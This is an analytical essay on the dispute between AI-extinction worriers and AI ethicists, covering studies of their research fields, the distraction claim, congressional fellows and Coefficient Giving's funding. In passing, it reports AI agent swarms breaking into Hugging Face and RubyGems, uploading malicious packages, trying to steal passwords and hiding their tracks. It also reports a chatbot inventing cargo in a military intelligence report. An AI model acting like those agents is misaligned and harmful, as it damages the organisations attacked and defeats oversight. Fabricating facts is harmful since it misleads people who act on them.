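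The same arithmetic would work for any other catastrophe. Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin, recalls the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create microscopic black holes that would eat the Earth from the inside. A 0.1% chance of that would also have meant 8 million expected deaths. Physicists ran the machine because they had good reason to put the chance far lower, since cosmic rays had been hitting the planet with greater energy for billions of years. Nobody has an argument that strong for or against an AI catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her alarm deserves some weight because she knows the incident better than almost anyone, but it is still an impression.

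Even a well-founded percentage would leave a moral problem. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a facial recognition program wrongly matched her face. They held her for eleven hours. Asking how many expected deaths her arrest is worth seems like the wrong question. Doomers tend to add up everyone's interests, which allows that comparison. But under most theories of rights, Woodruff has a claim against the Detroit police that a large number of expected deaths elsewhere cannot cancel.

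But her right limits what the police may do, and doesn't determine how a Senate committee should divide its staff between a bill on facial recognition and a bill on superintelligence. Extinction also matters to people with a special concern for the worst off, since the worst off would die with everybody else. Protecting rights would conflict with reducing expected deaths only if one had to be given up to get the other, for instance if Congress dropped its protections against discrimination in exchange for votes on a frontier safety bill. An ethicist could reasonably refuse that bargain no matter how many expected deaths the bill would prevent.

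For a legislator, the most important number is how much a particular law would reduce the risk. If a law cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it prevents 8 million expected deaths. If the chance is 0.1% and the law removes a tenth of it, it prevents 800,000. A law that makes no difference prevents none, even if Hubinger is right. A law could even do harm by moving AI development from a careful laboratory to a careless one. So the scale argument is a reason to value a law that works, but not evidence that a given bill would work.

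Doomers and the companies often slide from the first of these to the second. Futrelle notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year. Most of the remedies Amodei proposed, such as outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, would be voluntary.

Ordinary errors can also have enormous stakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help write it, and the chatbot had made up the cargo. According to Branko Marcetic in Jacobin, military planes had already taken off to support an armed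 boarding when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear.

This rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, it supports both camps. Somebody trusted a faulty product too much, which is what ethicists worry about, and the stakes were of the kind that doomers worry about. In 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that doomers were mostly people too rich, white or male to suffer from inequality, so they thought the biggest question was "can AI set off a nuclear weapon?" Her description may well be accurate, but the question turned out to be reasonable. One of the best answers to it is an ethicist's rule that a person must check the source before anyone acts on what the machine has written.

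### Did the ethicists underrate the technology?

By late 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and it could do a large part of a programmer's or a researcher's daily work. Groups of AI agents could also plan and carry out attacks on other organisations' computers. Futrelle lists several such attacks besides the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic admitted to four break-ins and Meta to one. OpenAI's agents also got into RubyGems, a store of code that programmers everywhere rely on. Outside researchers say the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there and tried to steal passwords, though OpenAI calls their activity "benign".

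Chowdhury and her colleagues used to call language models "spicy autocorrect". *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the fullest case against this description. It allows that the description was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys. Its main objection is that "it only predicts the next word" describes a mechanism, and a simple-sounding mechanism can have large effects. Carbon dioxide's 0.04% share of the atmosphere also sounds too small to matter. To predict words well across an enormous range of text, a model may have to build something like a picture of the world the text describes. Developers also now train models to work through problems step by step, so "predicts the next word" leaves out much of what the models do.

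The essay traces the autocorrect view to Emily Bender, the linguist behind the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender has argued that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn its meaning. If she is right, nothing such a system does could count as evidence that it understands. This is a respectable position in the philosophy of language, but it can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do next year, as many of the people who repeat it seem to think. In autumn 2025 the magazine *n+1* wrote that the technology's progress would stall, and three much stronger models came out within weeks.

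Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested that the mistake arose partly because researchers who expected fast progress tended to leave for industry, where the computing power is. By his account, people who listen mainly to universities therefore hear mainly from sceptics. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, complains of the same scepticism in mainstream newspapers and radio.

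Bender (2026) answers the charge of denialism in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She was replying to the head of an AI company and to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who is enthusiastic about AI, rather than to doomers, but doomers use the same word. She says people use it to dismiss critics as frightened or ill-informed, when in fact the critics understand the technology and oppose what companies are doing with it. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* to draw attention to the harm that AI companies do in making and selling their products. Mollick wanted critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they could find. Bender declined, saying it isn't her job to test the companies' products for them.

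That answers the complaint that critics have walked away from the conversation, but it is a poor answer on what AI can do, which matters to some of the ethicists' own advice. Bender and Hanna told workers that AI would not replace their jobs but would make them a lot worse. If they are right, workers mostly need protection from bad management and surveillance, but if they are wrong, workers also need an income after their jobs have gone. Some critics of the industry have seen this problem. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* says there is plenty of hype, but that calling everything hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on, including a crisis over jobs.

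Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* is harder for the ethicists to dismiss, because it appeared in *The Nation* and he shares many of their goals. He compares the summer's reports to cockroaches, since seeing one probably means you have an infestation. He expected progressive critics of AI to amplify the reports, but a "surprisingly large subset" shrugged them off as marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, some of them called that a publicity stunt too. Futrelle observes that nobody explained how an employee would be advertising his company by attacking it as he left.

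Phillips collected some of these reactions in Jacobin. Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked how exactly AI would kill everyone on Earth. Robinson's question is fair, and doomers often answer it badly. But Futrelle's essay shows why much of the argument about rogue machines can wait. A criminal or a hostile government could direct a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face at the controllers of a city's water filtration plant, and people can want a law about that risk without believing in superintelligence.

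Whittaker's 2023 reassurance to Fast Company that people "can still unplug the servers" also looks weaker now. They can do so only if they notice that something is wrong, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks.

Whether Bender was wrong about language models in 2021 now matters mainly for her reputation. But legislators need to know whether today's agents can break into a hospital's computers, and ethicists who dismiss reports that they can as marketing are giving bad advice.

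Their narrower claim, that AI is unreliable, has held up much better. In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so that a model can't pass by getting lucky with one wording. The 18 models tested could answer nearly all the questions when given several tries at each, but they were often inconsistent when the researchers repeated a question or changed it slightly. Most errors were in basic visual perception, and letting the models think for longer helped little there.

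Other tests find the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) asked models 2,876 short questions about images that people read easily, and found consistent weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) used tasks that require looking around a picture several times, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models solved 9 of 85 tasks (10.6%) and scored zero on most kinds of task. Developers have released stronger models since then.

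These models can be brilliant at mathematics and still be unreliable. The Google researchers used the company's own model, Gemini, for coding, data analysis and drafting help in their paper on how such models fail at elementary tasks. The ethicists were right that this unreliability matters most to people who can't choose whether to use the models. If a benefits agency runs 100,000 applications through a system that is right 97% of the time, it makes 3,000 wrong decisions, and the system's ability to work with the equations of fluid flow doesn't help those applicants.

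### Are calls for justice too vague to use?

One complaint against the ethicists is that they criticise whole social systems, and their recommendations are hard to turn into steps in building a model. An engineer who hears that a model should be "just" or "inclusive", for example, may not know what to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "Scoping Argument" and describe it without endorsing it. If true, it would matter a good deal for policy, because a regulator can't enforce a recommendation that doesn't specify what to do.

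Much of the ethicists' work, however, consists of specific measurements. When Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Engineers can work on closing that gap, and regulators can set a limit on it. Chowdhury's team at Twitter showed that the site's tool for cropping pictures favoured white women's faces. The team also ran an experiment on nearly 2 million accounts and found that the site's algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Elon Musk cut the team when he bought the company.

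Ethicists have also helped write requirements that an official could check. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which drew on their work, called on organisations to test a system for unequal effects before using it and to keep testing afterwards, with independent evaluators. It called on them to tell people in plain language that an automated system is involved, explain its decisions, and let anyone who gets a bad decision reach a person with the power to correct it.

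New York City has turned some of these ideas into law for hiring. Employers there who use software to screen candidates must have had it independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days in advance. The audit mostly compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. If it passes 60 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.5. Federal agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination since 1978.

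The New York law also leaves room for vagueness. It makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can report 0.5 and comply. Someone has to choose the minimum and decide which groups to compare, and those are political choices that engineering can't settle.

A right to appeal needs the same care. Rolling Stone India tells the story of an older Black woman in Los Angeles, whom it calls Mellow, who applied for housing through a system that ranks homeless people by a "vulnerability index". Caseworkers told her that her score made her ineligible. She appealed several times without success, then cornered a city official at a public event, and he approved a review to get her housed. Mellow had a right to appeal, of a sort, but she lacked a deadline for an answer and a reviewer who could overrule the score. A legislator can write both requirements in a sentence.

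Some of the ethicists' concerns can't be resolved by adjusting a model. Roytburg and Miller, for example, describe the field as asking whose values and interests a system serves. Sometimes the ethicists' answer is that nobody should build the system at all. Engineers may dislike that answer, but it is clear, and a ban is one of the easier rules to draft.

The doomers have more trouble defining and testing alignment than they usually admit. They want AI to be "aligned", but Bristow and colleagues ask whether it should be aligned with people's goals, interests, stated preferences or values. These can differ from each other and from one person to the next. Researchers often fall back on benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and treat a good result as a sign that the model is safe. An auditor in New York can at least calculate whether a hiring tool passes fewer women than men, but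 nobody has an agreed test for whether a model would escape human control if it had the chance.

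## Do studies bear out the talk of a feud and of distraction?

Most of the evidence for a feud is what a few dozen prominent people have said about each other in interviews, essays and open letters. Journalists look for quarrels, so these statements are a poor guide to how the two groups usually behave. Two teams have instead studied thousands of academic papers, and found that the groups say nothing about each other far more often than they fight. Other researchers have tested the distraction claim, but they have learned more about the public than about Congress.

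### Do the researchers fight or ignore each other?

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They then used a language model to remove papers that used the terms but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted papers that matched only safety terms as safety and those that matched only ethics terms as ethics. The other 609 papers (9.5%) matched both.

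"Safety" in this sense covers many more people than the doomers. The list of safety terms includes "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and even "validation", and many engineers who work on those have no opinion about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of 4,564 authors who had at least two papers each, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. If the two groups were about the same size and people picked their co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

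Part of that gap comes from the method. An author's label depends on the words in his papers, and those same papers create his links. When two people write about fairness together, the paper makes both more likely to get the ethics label, and their link then counts as evidence that ethics researchers work mostly with each other. If the labelling rule were taken literally, a pure safety author could never have worked with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have to belong wholly to both fields. So the 83.1% must rest on a looser way of sorting authors. It probably assigns many people who have worked on both sides to just one, since 51% of the authors in the network had matched terms from both lists.

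According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. In the table, 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers run through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and repeated the calculation, the figure was still 86.4%, so the reliance on a few well-connected people is a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide between the two fields.

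One result in the appendix points the other way. Measured by the share of possible pairs who can reach each other within five links, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers (16.9%) than to one another (15.0%). The share for mixed pairs is still below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. Only the safety researchers look tightly knit, at 23.6%.

Co-authorship can't show what people think of each other, which requires reading their papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest were safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other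 field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high, so each paper fell into one of four combinations of high and low scores.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
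| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

An example of coexistence would be an alignment paper that argues bias is a safety problem too but never discusses what ethicists have written about it. A bridging paper might take a safety technique for teaching a model human preferences and use it to ask whose preferences the model should learn. Some of the confrontational papers argue that people who fear losing control of AI overestimate how well the systems work.

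Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be classed as "radical confrontation" (1.48% against 0.34%). This fits the impression that ethicists do more of the attacking, but the numbers are small, at 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The label may also be too strong for some of them. The model scored engagement and integration, not hostility, so a courteous paper that discussed the other field's views at length and disagreed with them could fall into the same category as a denunciation.

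The classification is also shaky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons persuasive. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are weaker evidence of reliability because the two researchers had by then seen the model's answers.

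Agreement is too weak to read much into the difference between 59 bridging papers and 32 confrontational ones. The 95.4% share of disengaged papers is much more reliable. If the model missed real engagement in 3% of the papers it classified as disengaged, about 100 papers would move to the three rare modes, and more than 92% would still be disengaged.

"Mutual neglect" describes the researchers better than "feud". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Even the 163 papers outside the disengaged group contained little disagreement. A second model recorded 1,254 attitudes to particular risks and remedies in those papers and classified 71% as endorsing and 1.4% as contesting, although no human independently checked its judgements.

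It is also fairly normal for neighbouring fields to neglect each other's work. A researcher writing about the inner workings of a neural network has no particular reason to discuss hiring law. We would need the same figures for another pair of fields, such as computer security and privacy, to know whether these two ignore each other more than usual.

All of this is weak evidence about Washington. Peer reviewers tend to strike out insults, which is one reason Gebru's and Hinton's sharpest remarks come from interviews. Most people who brief Senate staff don't write conference papers, and a feud among a dozen famous people could do political damage even if thousands of researchers ignored it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out social media, funding and lobbying, though they say the last two may be among the main causes of confrontation.

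The difference matters for anyone who wants to repair the relationship. Arnold and Toner wrote mainly about people who attack each other. If most researchers on the two sides have never dealt with each other, a joint workshop might do more good than a truce between Gebru and Yudkowsky.

### Do extinction warnings make people worry less about present harms?

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about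 AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated AI's risks in up to three ways: whether AI could cause a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If extinction warnings are a distraction, people who had just read them should give present harms lower ratings than the control group did. The table shows how much those ratings differed from the control group's.

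| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, meaning people were slightly more concerned about present harms after reading about extinction. Only the first, +0.18, is clearly distinguishable from chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

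The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the title's "do not distract" is a bit stronger than the results support. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about more harms. That experiment's published figures are consistent with a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not 0.4. If extinction headlines make people take present harms less seriously, the effect is probably too small to matter.

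People also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than her paper's title did, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now.

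When the paper was published, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan publicly admitted that he had been wrong about distraction. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also pointed out that the experiments tested individuals' opinions, whereas the distraction claim is partly about the coalitions that try to influence policy. He didn't think the evidence supported the claim about coalitions either.

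The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of what the ethicists fear. Each participant read five headlines once and answered questions straight away, whereas the alarm in September 2026 lasted for weeks. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could give both extinction and biased hiring a 9 out of 10, so the ratings could easily miss a trade-off between them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a list of eighteen, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this fifteen times. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs did best, followed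 by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

The people who ran this test have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the marketing group that campaigns on AI safety, and their co-authors came from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for rules that would help prevent extinction, so they would presumably have liked to find that people respond to warnings about it, which makes their result more believable. But they also recommend campaigning on jobs and children to get those rules, so the result suits their strategy.

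Three messages per theme is also very few. One odd line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have done better.

Still, if people prefer messages about jobs when they have to choose, extinction warnings are unlikely to be distracting them from jobs. The result is only partly good news for the ethicists, because inequality, which is much closer to their traditional work than children's safety is, was also one of the weaker themes. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a sixteen-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

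### How do foundations, newspapers and legislators divide their attention?

A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either. But a committee with one free morning has to pick a subject, a newspaper has only so many reporters, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups. The distraction claim could therefore be false of the public but true of committees, newspapers and foundations.

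*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an early test of the distraction claim, a 2023 analysis of attention data. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the doomers than to the ethicists, compared the months before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. He found that the ethicists had mostly gained attention. Prominent ethicists gained Twitter followers faster than before, and Google searches for their names and organisations held steady or rose.

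He also tried to isolate the effect of the warnings with a statistical model of the search data. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their normal variation, searches for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "copyright" fell by about the same amount. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that, apart from general interest in AI, no outside event affected both kinds of search, which he admitted was unrealistic.

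Grants are more informative because they reflect real choices. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant, and gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The ethicists' funding did not collapse. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and nobody can say what Ford would have given without the extinction statement.

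Press coverage is easier to measure. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to categorize the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. In North America, 50.9% of the articles mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and fake election content, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, and 6.7% mentioned existential risks. Across all 27 countries in the sample, discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

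The model made many mistakes, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the examples humans had identified. Even if the model missed 30% of the articles about existential risk, the true share in North America would be below 10%. A bigger worry is that the researchers failed to retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents newspapers that charge readers. The sample also ends two years before the panic of September 2026, when the share about existential risk must have been much higher.

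A small share doesn't quite refute the distraction claim, because stories about discrimination could still have become rarer as stories about extinction became more common. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) comes closer to testing this by comparing coverage before and after ChatGPT. The share of AI articles that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The space for bad news about AI was evidently not fixed, which undermines one of the assumptions behind the distraction claim. But it also became more common to mention "AI risks" without explaining them, and such articles do little to help someone fighting a biased benefits system.

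Worldwide, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that some right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI that could "annihilat[e] humankind", while left-leaning ones wrote about hate speech in chatbots' answers. Conservative and progressive senators may therefore have read quite different accounts of what is wrong with AI.

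In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, grouping about fifteen hours of testimony by theme. She concluded that the hearings did sideline present harms such as discrimination, scams and pollution, but mainly because of the promise of enormous benefits. Industry witnesses talked about AI curing cancer and stopping climate change, often adding that it couldn't do these things yet, and senators repeated the promises without that caveat. Witnesses and senators also treated AI as unstoppable and spoke of a contest with China.

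This is a different distraction from the one the ethicists usually complain about, and it hurts the doomers too. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause, he said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared AI to a gold rush. But the doomers also contributed to the distraction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the letter asking for a pause, told the senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, a figure that could easily have drawn their attention away from his warning.

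Leach shares many of the ethicists' views, and another reader might have grouped the testimony differently. She also didn't measure how much time each risk received. The titles of the hearings give a rough idea. One was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes. The other four had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation". None was specifically about extinction, although the witnesses at the "Principles" hearing were Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, who have all warned about it.

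Lawmakers don't always separate the two camps' concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that a discussion among members of a House subcommittee in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential". One congressman was worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to make pornography with a real person's likeness. A third feared that an AI system with moral scruples might stop the American military from using lethal force. This is a worry about losing control of AI, but few doomers would recognise it as theirs.

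Properly testing the distraction claim on Congress would require counting hearing hours, bills and staff assignments for each kind of risk, before and after the spring of 2023, to see whether present harms got less attention afterward. A single meeting can't show that, and neither can six hearings that all took place after the warnings began.

The states are only a partial comparison with Washington, but they matter because they have passed laws on AI while Congress mostly has not. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks in state committees' reports on AI with those in research papers, most of them on human-computer interaction. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, and overreliance on AI in 27% and 32%. The clearest mismatch was that the committees mentioned unlikely but very severe scenarios significantly less often than the researchers did. At the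 state level, at least, doomers have more reason than ethicists to complain of neglect.

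## How do money and party politics divide the two camps?

Academic papers reveal little about the money and politics behind the quarrel. Different fortunes fund the two camps, and the one behind the doomers is much larger. Each camp also had its own allies in government when it came to Washington, and the second Trump administration has been hostile to both camps.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI experts in offices across Washington. Open Philanthropy gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the foundation had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

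The experts came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million more in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon paid its fellows' salaries while they worked for a member of Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do. A senator whose staff knew nothing about language models could add someone who did without paying a salary.

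*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) listed where Politico had found fellows working. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, as did Richard Blumenthal, a senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

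Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits AI systems, objected specifically to licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to build or release certain models. Only a few companies could afford to comply, she said, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." She thought Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because it would benefit the firms in its own network.

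Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had at first run the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing them, according to The New American. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

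Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any of them changed a bill. Offices that already cared about AI were the most likely to want a fellow, so one would expect to find fellows in the most active offices even if they had no influence. Heinrich, Rounds and Young later helped Schumer produce the document that closed the AI Insight Forums. It asked mainly for more spending on AI, which suggests that if their fellows were steering them toward licensing, they had little success.

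Blumenthal fits the suspicion better, because he did propose licensing. But Altman had publicly recommended it to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May, so Blumenthal would have known about it without a junior aide. To prove influence, a reporter would need drafts from before and after a fellow arrived, or a comparison with similar senators who had no fellow.

The ethicists' worry applies even if no fellow wrote a clause of legislation, because an aide who answers a senator's first questions about AI helps decide which dangers the senator hears about. Horizon replies that the host directs the work, but that doesn't fully answer the worry, since the host wanted a fellow because nobody in the office knew the subject. A fellow's influence can also continue after the fellowship, as many get permanent jobs in government.

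The doomers were building more than a network of fellows. Matsakis found several new think tanks in Washington that autumn, most of them linked to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from a group that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. But Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Moskovitz's money therefore can't entirely explain the groups' shared outlook.

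### The doomers' main funder

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to help more donors besides its founders (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

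Most of the large grants described in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) pay for research rather than lobbying. The largest, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution for alignment work. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. According to the article, Redwood was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, so the doomers' main funder also supports some of the people who produce the evidence about AI's dangers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that this work would not exist without philanthropy. He is probably right, and the funding isn't a reason to reject Redwood's findings, but an ethicist who already distrusts the funder will want someone else to check them.

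The funder also has close ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first fundraising round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He no longer stands to profit personally, but his charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

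Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, expected much of it to go to nonprofits that share the donors' view of AI, including some that check Anthropic's safety claims. One of these, the testing organisation METR, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Others have no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

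Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but some doomers share Raji's suspicion about the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and wants companies to stop building more powerful models, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is hard to test because a funder can turn down a campaign for many reasons.

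Some facts don't fit Raji's theory. Someone protecting Anthropic would have little reason to fund groups that want to stop frontier development, yet Matsakis notes that Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute, which asked for a pause in 2023. Moskovitz's fortune also comes from Facebook, now Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, called the fear of extinction "preposterous". The foundation seems to fund a view that some AI companies share and others detest.

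### The institute behind the call for a truce

Arnold and Toner worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The foundation added $42 million in 2021, and CSET said its total funding for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million. Nearly all of CSET's money had therefore come from the doomers' side when Arnold and Toner asked the camps to stop fighting in August 2024.

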